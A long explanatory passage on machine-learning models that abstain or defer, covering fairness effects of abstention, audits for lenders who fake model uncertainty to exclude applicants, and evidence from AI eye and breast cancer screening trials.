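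The tail of a bell curve thins out proportionally faster the further it is from the centre. If a group's margins are centred above zero, its wrong answers lie in the more distant tail, so each rise in the threshold removes a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones. If the margins are centred below zero, the right answers lie in the more distant tail, and each rise removes a larger fraction of them instead.

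The next table shows this for three invented groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Thresholds of 1 and 2 correspond to outputs of about 0.88 and 0.98. Each cell gives accuracy, with coverage in brackets.

| Mean margin | No abstention | *τ* = 1 | *τ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% (100%) | 95.6% (52%) | 99.2% (16%) |
| 0.25 | 59.9% (100%) | 68.2% (33%) | 76.6% (5%) |
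| −0.25 | 40.1% (100%) | 31.8% (33%) | 23.4% (5%) |

A group can improve and still fall further behind another group. The gap between the top two rows grows from 24 to 27 percentage points at the first threshold. It narrows to 23 at the second, where the model answers only one in twenty cases from the weaker group.

Real margins may not be symmetric, and abstention can then lower a model's accuracy on a group even when that accuracy starts above 50%. Suppose a model is right but unsure about six people in a group and wrong but confident about the other four. Its accuracy falls from 60% to zero if it abstains whenever it is unsure.

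An accuracy below 50% on a choice between two answers is much more plausible when researchers group people by the true answer as well as by a visible trait, as with patients who have a tube and no fluid. A hospital cannot set a separate threshold for those patients, because it is using the model to find out whether they have fluid.

### Fixing the model before it abstains

A separate threshold would not help the middle group in the table much either, even if the operator could identify its members, because the model performs poorly on them. At a threshold of 4, the model would answer about one case in ten thousand from that group and still be right only 89% of the time.

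Jones and colleagues studied models trained for similar accuracy across groups with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which reduces error on whichever group the model currently performs worst on. When the resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining on any cases, abstention improved accuracy for every group.

Lee and colleagues instead require the features that the model learns to meet a condition called sufficiency, which means that once those features are known, a person's group gives no further information about the true answer. The scores can then be calibrated within each group, so that a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time for both men and women. They prove that if the scores are calibrated this way, raising the threshold increases both accuracy and precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) in every group. This rules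 out the pattern in group B above, where the model's confident answers were right only a third of the time.

Training such a model starts with fitting a separate predictor for each group on the shared features. The features are then penalised when the predictor for a person's own group does better than the predictor for a randomly chosen group. If all the predictors agree, knowing a person's group no longer helps. This method needs training data that records each person's group, which many organisations don't collect.

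They compared their method with ordinary training and group DRO on the three datasets above and on Adult, a set of US census records from 1994 with income as the target and sex as the group. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent and then the gap in precision between the two groups in percentage points, both averaged over all levels of coverage:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
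|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, altered | 93.1 / 22.0 | 91.1 / 11.6 | 88.7 / 2.1 |
| CelebA | 85.2 / 9.4 | 96.5 / 1.8 | 97.5 / 1.3 |
| CivilComments | 88.8 / 2.6 | 94.4 / 1.3 | 94.3 / 1.0 |
| CheXpert | 92.9 / 6.4 | 93.3 / 8.0 | 93.4 / 3.1 |

The Adult result is the most dramatic but also the least natural, because Lee and colleagues created the bias by deleting all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. Adult is also the only dataset on which average accuracy fell after the fairness correction. An operator with a fixed limit on errors would typically have to let the model answer fewer of those cases after the correction, though these averages don't show how many fewer. Average accuracy rose on the other three datasets, so there is no sign that the correction generally reduces coverage.

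Group DRO widened the precision gap on the X-rays, so a method that helps on one dataset can make things worse on another. Precision also doesn't count missed cases. A smaller precision gap on CheXpert means reports of fluid are about equally trustworthy with and without a device, but it doesn't show which group has more missed cases.

The same idea applies to predicted quantities such as costs. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves that, with sufficient features, squared error falls in every subgroup as the model answers fewer cases.

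### Choosing how often to abstain on each group

Another approach leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its decisions afterwards. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the operator fix the coverage for each group in advance. Their method then looks for the lowest error rate achievable under demographic parity, which they apply only to the cases the model answers: among those, the share of positive decisions must be the same in every group.

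Suppose a lender's model would approve 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, but has to abstain on ten people of each sex. If it abstains on six men it would have approved and four it would have refused, it approves 24 of the remaining 90 men. If it abstains on ten women it would have refused, it approves 24 of the remaining 90 women. The two approval rates are now equal, although no individual prediction has changed.

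Whether anything changes for the applicants depends on the reviewers. If they decide the twenty cases as the model would have, the lender still approves 30 men and 24 women. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that whoever handles the cases the model abstains on does so accurately and fairly, and they warn practitioners not to overlook this assumption.

Here the operator chooses how much coverage to give up. Schreuder and Chzhen tested abstention rates from 1% to 20%, always the same for men and women. On the Adult dataset, the classifier satisfied parity and matched or exceeded the original's accuracy at fairly low abstention rates. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, abstaining on 1% of cases kept the original accuracy and made the decisions much fairer.

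That last result is less favourable than it sounds. Each test on the German data used 200 people, so 1% is two people, and the results varied considerably between repetitions. Two abstentions cannot do much to equalise approval rates, so most of the improvement must come from the other part of the method, which adjusts the cut-off between yes and no separately for each group. This requires knowing each applicant's sex and using it in the decision, which may be impossible or forbidden for an operator.

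The method works with any classifier that produces a score and needs only unlabelled cases to set the cut-offs, so an operator can collect extra data on a small group without waiting to learn the true answers. It also controls the reviewers' workload. The earlier deferral method of Madras and colleagues could also promote fairness, but Schreuder and Chzhen object that it offered no direct control over how many cases went to a person.

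*Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) notes that demographic parity (positive decisions at the same rate in every group) and sufficiency (a score that means the same thing for everybody) cannot both hold if the true rates differ between groups. If 30% of one group and 10% of another default on their loans, a calibrated score has to average 30% in the first group and 10% in the second. A score with equal averages would be wrong about at least one group. An operator therefore has to choose between the two goals.

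### Small groups and missing answers

A model that is equally accurate for every group when it answers may still answer much less often for some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, because the model was trained on fewer examples of them. In the arrangement the paper studies, the human decision-maker sees the model's prediction only when the model's uncertainty is low enough, so decisions about people from those groups are more likely to be made without the model's help. This may protect them if the model is poor, or expose them to the decision-maker's prejudice.

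Schreuder and Chzhen's method can equalise coverage between the groups an operator names, and Yin and colleagues (2024) designed algorithms that learn to balance abstention across groups. But coverage can be equal for men and women but very low for women over 80, for example. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for checking only coarse groups. Its own method examines every subgroup in the data. When a subgroup has too few cases for a firm estimate, the method decides those cases consistently with the broader subgroups they belong to, instead of abstaining. Members of small subgroups then get an answer, but it will be wrong if they really differ from the broader group.

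### Uncertainty as a pretext

The unequal abstentions described so far were accidental, but an operator can also use abstention to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a convoluted review with demanding requirements, where many give up. The lender's records then show few refusals, and the delays look like reasonable caution.

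To do this, the lender needs a model that reports low confidence for the chosen applicants. Rabanser and colleagues show that the lender can retrain an existing model to behave this way without changing its top prediction for each applicant. The lender therefore still knows who is likely to repay, and an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong.

In one experiment on credit data, researchers aimed the manipulation at people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the dataset. Accuracy barely changed, going from 91.7% to 91.8% overall and from 93.6% to 93.7% among the targeted people. The researchers carried out the manipulation themselves on standard datasets, so the experiments show that it is feasible, but not whether any lender does it.

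### Checking whether the doubt is real

The manipulation is detectable in the model's calibration, because the model is right about the targeted people far more often than its confidence scores imply. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor run the model on reference cases with known answers, group the predictions by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The model fails the audit if any gap exceeds an agreed tolerance.

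Checking each confidence band matters because an overall average can hide errors in a small group. In the credit experiment, the average calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, while the error in the targeted band was 0.114. Even that figure understates the error for the targeted people, because the band also includes people about whom the model is really uncertain. For example, a band might contain 100 such people and 50 targeted people, all given a confidence of 60%. If the model is right about 60 of the 100 and 47 of the 50, its accuracy is 71% across the band, 11 points above the stated confidence. For the targeted people alone, its accuracy is 94%, a gap of 34 points.

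A lender could try to cheat the audit by submitting invented scores. The proposal prevents this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to a particular model and proves that the scores came from it, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed. The audit still needs the calibration test, because a manipulated model can produce misleading scores that pass this proof. Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone can alter a network's confidence on a chosen region of inputs without changing its other outputs.

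The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model and an estimated 333 seconds per case for a ResNet-50 that guesses ages from photographs. At those rates, 1,000 reference cases would take seven minutes for the credit model and almost four days for the ResNet-50, which is small by current standards.

Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as grounds for further investigation rather than proof of intent, because models also become miscalibrated for innocent reasons, such as changes in the population. A pass is weak evidence against manipulation if the reference set contains few of the targeted people, and in the researchers' experiments detection got worse as those people became scarcer. The auditor must therefore have some idea of whom the lender might want to exclude. Milder manipulation is also harder to detect, but it separates the targeted people less cleanly from everyone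 else.

A lender could also make its model genuinely unsure about certain applicants by collecting little information about them, or by discarding the details that would distinguish good risks from bad ones. Even if the model is trained honestly and its scores are perfectly calibrated, these applicants will still end up in the slow queue. Rabanser and colleagues mention tampering with training data as another way to get this result, but consider it harder to control and more likely to reduce accuracy. A lender that wants to lose these customers may accept those drawbacks.

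Calibration also does not cover what happens after the model abstains. A lender with a perfectly calibrated model can set a high confidence threshold and make the review so burdensome that few applicants finish it. To detect this, an auditor would need to follow the applicants referred for review and record, for each group, how long they waited, how many gave up and how many eventually got the loan.

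## Eye screening and the images a model will not grade

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best early. Screening programmes therefore photograph the eyes of people with diabetes who have noticed nothing wrong with their sight.

In many programmes, a nurse photographs the patient's eyes and a specialist elsewhere examines the images. When a model replaces the specialist, the software first checks whether each photograph is clear enough to grade, and only then looks for disease. If a photograph is too dark or blurred, the software refers the patient to an eye doctor without giving a grade. This referral depends on the quality of the image, not on the model's confidence about disease.

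The rule is cautious in principle, because the software never clears a patient based on an unreadable photograph. But it protects only the patients who then see the eye doctor.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists when Google tried its eye-screening system there, according to the April 2020 MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes eight months of visits to 11 clinics, where the researchers watched nurses use the system and interviewed them. The visits ran alongside a study of the model's accuracy.

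Before the system arrived, nurses looked at each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist. Most could recognise disease but not judge its severity. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one told the researchers. Nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and typically got answers one to two weeks later. Some sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and usually had an answer within days.

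The model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The software also had to upload each image, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours.

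Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected images. They were especially frustrated when they thought the image showed a healthy eye and the follow-up appointment was unnecessary.

Doubtful images used to go to a specialist while the patient stayed at home, but under the new system patients had to travel when the software could not read their images. The researchers partly reversed this during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records and referred only the patients who needed it. She reports less unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but she gives no figures and was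 writing on her employer's blog. The change also takes up the time of specialists, who were already scarce.

### The later Thai trial

Between December 2018 and March 2020, a larger study tested the system at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients and compared the model with regional retina specialists at detecting sight-threatening disease. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who were correctly identified, was 91.4% for the model and 84.8% for the specialists. Specificity, the share of people without the disease who were correctly cleared, was 95.4% for the model and 95.5% for the specialists.

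The trial is good evidence that the model can match specialists at reading photographs in ordinary clinics, but weaker evidence about the default of referring patients whose images it cannot grade. The trial left out people if staff could not photograph either eye. It referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or an ungradable image, but that total does not separate patients with signs of disease from those referred only because of an ungradable image. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so they could catch what the model missed. A programme that adopts the model to save specialists' time would lose some of that protection.

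In a commentary published with the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called several supposed advantages "implied but unproven", including better attendance after referral and more objective decisions about which images are ungradable. They also pointed out that finding more disease achieves little where patients cannot get specialist care.

### The IDx-DR trial

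IDx-DR was the first diagnostic AI that US regulators authorised to work without a clinician checking its results. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of the system that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system's maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

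Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same people, and an independent reading centre graded them. The trial therefore had something screening programmes rarely have, a reference grade even for people whose images the software had rejected.

If the software rejected an image, staff could try up to three times. They then gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and could try three more times. Of the 852 people with a reference grade, 819 (96.1%) got a result. Among those 819, the system detected more-than-mild retinopathy with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

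Those two figures exclude the other 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. The table shows accuracy recalculated from the trial's raw counts. Its top row differs slightly from the published figures because those come from a statistical model, which also adjusts specificity for the trial's deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients.

| Treatment of the 33 ungradable people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
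|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Count all of them as errors | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Count all of them as referrals | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

The rule slightly raises sensitivity if everyone whose images are ungradable sees an eye doctor, but leads to 23 unnecessary visits. If none of them goes, sensitivity falls below the trial's 85% target. The same software can therefore meet its target in one town and miss it in another where poor bus service keeps people from getting to the eye doctor.

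Abràmoff and colleagues report a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7% and specificity of 89.8%, calculated by assuming that the system was wrong about all 40 participants who lacked a reference grade. The 33 people with ungradable images are a separate group, and this calculation does not count them against the system.

### Why some programmes reject so many more images

Eye drops that widen the pupils, rather than a difference between the two models, may explain much of the gap between the 4% of people who were ungradable in the American trial and the more than a fifth of images that were ungradable in Thailand. In the IDx-DR trial, 23.6% of participants needed the drops to get a result. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* found a similar effect with a hand-held camera and human graders, where widening the pupils cut the share of patients with at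 least one ungradable eye from 31.0% to 11.4%.

However, the IDx-DR protocol allowed up to 30 minutes for the drops to work, which is a long time for a nurse who sees dozens of patients an hour. *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program*, about an American programme with human readers, expresses doubt that primary care staff would be comfortable giving drops routinely with no eye specialist present. In that programme, 54.9% of referrals happened because the reader could not assess at least one eye.

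Whether an image is usable also depends on who operates the camera. MDedge reported in 2024 on a Temple University study in which photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, which had a photographer trained in eye imaging. Programmes most want to use the models in primary care, because people with diabetes already go there.

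A photograph can also be bad because of the patient's eye. Cataracts cloud the lens in front of the retina, and in the IDx-DR trial staff needed more attempts to get a usable image when patients had them. In Scotland's national programme, people with ungradable images had a mean age of 72, according to *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*. The people the default sends on a second journey are therefore often old, and some already see poorly.

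It is less clear how many patients with ungradable images have retinopathy. In the IDx-DR trial, 30% of the 33 people who got no result had it, compared with 24% of those who got one, but the group was too small to establish a difference. Of 3,567 Scots with ungradable images at their first screening, 10.0% had retinopathy at the next one, 61.6% had none, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. An American study, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, followed 799 patients with ungradable images and found that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them. However, it included only patients who had a full eye examination within a year, and people who skip the examination may differ from those who attend.

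### What happens to 1,000 patients

In this invented example, a programme screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have retinopathy. The software cannot grade the images of 20% of the people screened. Retinopathy is equally common among people with gradable and ungradable images, so 80 of the people with the disease get a grade and 20 do not. On gradable images, the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Half of all the people referred attend their appointment, and the eye doctor makes no mistakes.

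| | People | With retinopathy | Referred | Attend | Retinopathy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, signs of disease | 144 | 72 | 144 | 72 | 36 |
| Graded, clear | 656 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ungradable | 200 | 20 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 344 | 172 | 46 |

A study of the model would report a sensitivity of 90%, because the model detected 72 of the 80 cases with gradable images. The programme found 46 of all 100 cases. Of the 54 people it missed, the model wrongly cleared 8. The others never saw a doctor, although 36 of them had a correct positive result. The remaining 10 had no result. Nobody will count those 10 as errors, because the model made no prediction about them and no examination shows that they were ill.

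Getting more people to the clinic would help more here than improving the model. The programme would find about nine more cases if attendance rose from 50% to 60%, but only two more if the model's sensitivity rose from 90% to 95%.

Patients with ungradable photographs also take up much of the clinic's time. They make up 58% of referrals, but only one in ten has the disease, compared with half of those with a positive result. If a specialist reviews the 200 rejected photographs remotely, as in the amended Thai protocol, and can read 150 of them correctly, 135 healthy people no longer need an appointment. But if attendance stays at half, the programme still finds only 46 cases. It finds more only if the patients who still need to travel become more likely to go, or if the clinic uses the freed appointments to follow up with them.

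Published accuracy figures can leave out some patients. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, from Liberia, evaluates accuracy among participants with gradable images. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* excluded patients who did not return for the follow-up screening. Both exclusions are reasonable for measuring how well a model reads photographs, but a health ministry cannot use the results to predict how much disease its programme will find.

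### Rejections and attendance in recent programmes

Rejection rates still vary widely. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 trade review, gives a range of 8% to 39% of images for the Thai programme. A low rate is not necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared a model with human graders on 686 eyes in an Indian public clinic. The graders rejected 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts, while the model rejected only 4, so it accepted at least 46 that the graders considered unreadable. This model would look far more reliable than Google's on a dashboard, with almost no patients making a wasted journey, but some of its "clear" results would rest on images in which a person could not have ruled out disease.

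Evidence on attendance is more encouraging. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 275 patients needed a referral. Of those who got the AI result immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports on ACCESS, a trial with young people. In that trial, 64% of those with abnormal results from an AI examination at their diabetes visit went on to see an eye-care provider, compared with 22% in the control group. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of six studies, includes a non-randomised American study in which 35.5% attended within three months with AI and 12% without it.

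Even in ACCESS, more than a third of the young people with abnormal results did not complete the follow-up. Follow-up probably improved because patients hear the result while still in the clinic. Patients with ungradable images are told only that the photograph failed, which is a weaker reason to travel, so follow-up may not improve for them.

The number of people affected is growing. Google says its model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. Wang (2025), the company's country director for Thailand, announced about a million free screenings there over ten years. If the referral rate matches that of the Thai trial, these screenings will send about 31,500 people a year to eye doctors, or nearly 160 for each of the 200 retinal specialists the country had in 2020.

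## Breast screening and the sorting of scans by confidence

When a model cannot classify a breast scan confidently, it can defer the scan to the radiologists who would have read it anyway. As long as radiologists are available, the woman has nothing extra to do, whereas a patient may have to travel to another clinic if eye-screening software rejects their photograph. Researchers have also studied deferral on a much larger scale in breast screening than in eye screening, including in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

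### Two radiologists for every scan

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological* notes that several countries struggle to keep this up because they lack experienced breast radiologists.

In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's four images. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If they still suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. Most of this work concerns healthy women. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that for every 1,000 women screened at 12 German sites, the programme recalled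 about 42, recommended a biopsy for about 10 and found cancer in about 6.

Double reading still misses cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, are the best available measure of what screening missed, although some start growing only after the scan.

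### Leaving the confident cases to the model

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a model that classifies only the scans it is confident about. The model scores each scan from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. It clears scans that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

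The researchers trained the model on scans from six German screening sites and tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans from two others. They weighted the results to match the mix of cases in a real programme. Whenever the model abstained, the simulation used a radiologist's original decision.

| Who decides | Normal scans cleared by the model, as a share of all scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
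|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, model clears many scans and flags few | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Both, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, model clears fewer scans and flags more | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

When the model had to decide every scan, it did worse than a radiologist. At the main setting, which the researchers had chosen on separate data, the model and radiologist together found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone. In a group of 10,000 women with 60 detectable cancers, one radiologist would find about 52 and raise about 660 false alarms, while the combination would find about 54 and raise about 570. These false alarms would go to the consensus conference, so not all of the women would be recalled.

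The last row finds more cancers but raises more false alarms than the radiologist.

The test included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so a pair of radiologists scores 100% by definition, and the 87.2% is one radiologist's share of what the pair found. The simulation could show that the model helps one radiologist catch cancers a colleague would have caught, but not that a programme with two radiologists would find more cancers. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work.

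### Learning from past decisions when to defer

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to*, clinicians, simulated a system called CoDoC, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the work in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, which matters because hospitals often cannot modify a product they have bought. It adds a second, much simpler program that looks only at the model's score and decides whether to use the model's answer or defer to the clinicians. The program learns this from past cases:

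1. For each past scan, collect the model's score, the clinicians' decision, and the true answer from a biopsy or follow-up.
2. Sort the scans into four groups, according to whether the woman had cancer and whether the clinicians flagged her scan. For each group, estimate a smooth curve of how common each score is.
3. At every score, use these curves to compare the benefit of deferring with its cost. If the model would clear the scan, the benefit is the cancers that clinicians would catch, and the cost is the healthy women they would flag. If the model would flag the scan, the benefit is the healthy women they would clear, and the cost is the cancers they would miss.
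4. Defer at the scores where the benefit is larger.

The comparison uses a weight *λ* between 0 and 1, which sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. At a score *z* where the model would clear the scan, the advantage of deferring is

*λ* · *p*(*z*, flagged | cancer) − (1 − *λ*) · *p*(*z*, flagged | no cancer),

where *p*(*z*, flagged | cancer) is the share of women with cancer who have that score and whose scans the clinicians flagged. In an invented example, take a narrow band of low scores in which clinicians flagged 2% of all the cancers in the records and 0.4% of all the healthy women. With *λ* = 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 × 2% − 0.5 × 0.4% = 0.8%, so CoDoC defers. In a band of even lower scores, clinicians might have flagged only 0.1% of the cancers and again 0.4% of the healthy women. The advantage is then negative, and CoDoC lets the model clear those scans.

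The smoothing in step 2 matters when the records contain few cancers, because many thresholds may then do equally well on the past cases, leaving an engineer no good reason to choose one over another. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the threshold search that Leibig and colleagues used. The two gave nearly identical results with plenty of records, but CoDoC did better on new cases when records were scarce.

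The main test used scans of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Because of this long follow-up, the test includes cancers that the radiologists had missed, which the German simulation lacked. In Britain the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion, and a third may settle disagreements. The table gives approximate counts calculated from the reported rates.

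| Who decides | Cancers missed, of 414 | False alarms, of 25,442 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 134 | 990 |
| Model alone | 145 | 1,550 |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 131 | 790 |
| CoDoC, set to reduce missed cancers | 120 | 1,250 |

CoDoC deferred to the full British procedure and cut the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. At the first setting, it reduced false alarms by about 20% without missing more cancers. (The paper's summary gives 25%, but the specificities reported in the paper imply the lower figure.) At the second setting, it missed 14 fewer cancers than the radiologists but raised about 260 more false alarms.

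Deferral does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial models that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It improved three of them. For the two best models, deferral offered almost no improvement, even when the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases. Those models were clearly better than the radiologists, and their scores did not show where a radiologist would have done better.

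### What the simulations assume

Both simulations assume that radiologists would read the referred scans as they had before. But the recorded decisions come from a time when radiologists read every scan, including the easy ones, so they cannot show how radiologists would read a scan if they knew that the model had abstained. Google DeepMind (2023) also called CoDoC's medical setting hypothetical.

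In practice, Vara's product would show its confident answers to a radiologist as suggestions. Leibig and colleagues therefore also assumed in their simulation that the radiologist accepts every suggestion, right or wrong. They argued that a radiologist who corrected some of the model's errors could only improve the results, but acknowledged that a radiologist might also reject correct suggestions.

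### Tags and warnings in the German programme

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, followed a later version of Vara's software in routine use between July 2021 and February 2023. It analysed 461,818 women and involved 119 radiologists. The software did two things:

- It tagged the least suspicious scans, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' list of work. Radiologists still read them.
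- It kept a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If they judged it unsuspicious, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and they could change their decision or keep it.

The software gave no assessment of the remaining scans, about 42%. The warning appeared only after the first reading, which was meant to limit automation bias.

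Radiologists did not accept all the software's advice. They saw 2,233 warnings and changed their decision after 1,077 of them, slightly less than half. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also sent 8,032 scans that the software had tagged normal to the consensus conference and found 20 cancers among them.

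After statistical adjustment, the programme detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the German figures needed adjusting

Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, so scans were not assigned to the two groups at random. They could also see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, where they could go through them quickly, and then switched to the old viewer for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in the other at consensus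 conferences. As a result, the group without AI received a larger share of the suspicious scans.

The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. For each scan, they estimated how likely it was to be read with the software, given the tag and which radiologists read it. They gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group. The next table compares the raw and adjusted figures per 1,000 women. Some of the raw figures are calculated here from the study's counts.

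| | Cancers found, with AI | Cancers found, without AI | Recalls, with AI | Recalls, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal, raw | 0.13 | 0.23 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Not tagged normal, raw | 15.7 | 12.5 | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| All scans, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| All scans, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The finding on detection looks fairly solid. Among scans without the tag, where nearly all the cancers are, detection was higher with AI even before the adjustment. The finding on recalls is weaker, because raw recall rates were higher with AI for both kinds of scan. Adjusting for the tag alone would not change that, so the lower adjusted rate must come from adjusting for which radiologists read the scans. That adjustment is reasonable, since some radiologists recall more women than others, but it makes the claim of unchanged recalls depend heavily on the statistical model.

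Eisemann and colleagues checked the model with a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero. The estimated difference in detection was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This result showed no sign of bias, but it was too imprecise to rule out moderate bias.

### One radiologist or two in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to the two groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) describes recruitment at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

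In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The score measures risk rather than confidence. One radiologist reads the scans in the middle of the scale, where a model might be unsure, just as one reads the scans that are almost certainly normal. A second radiologist reads only the scans most likely to show cancer.

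An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, and every scan was read at least once, the average fell from 2 readings per scan to 1.12, so only about 12% of scans can have had a second reader.

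Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which was the trial's main outcome. They had designed the trial to test whether AI was non-inferior, which meant ruling out an increase of more than 20% in this rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target.

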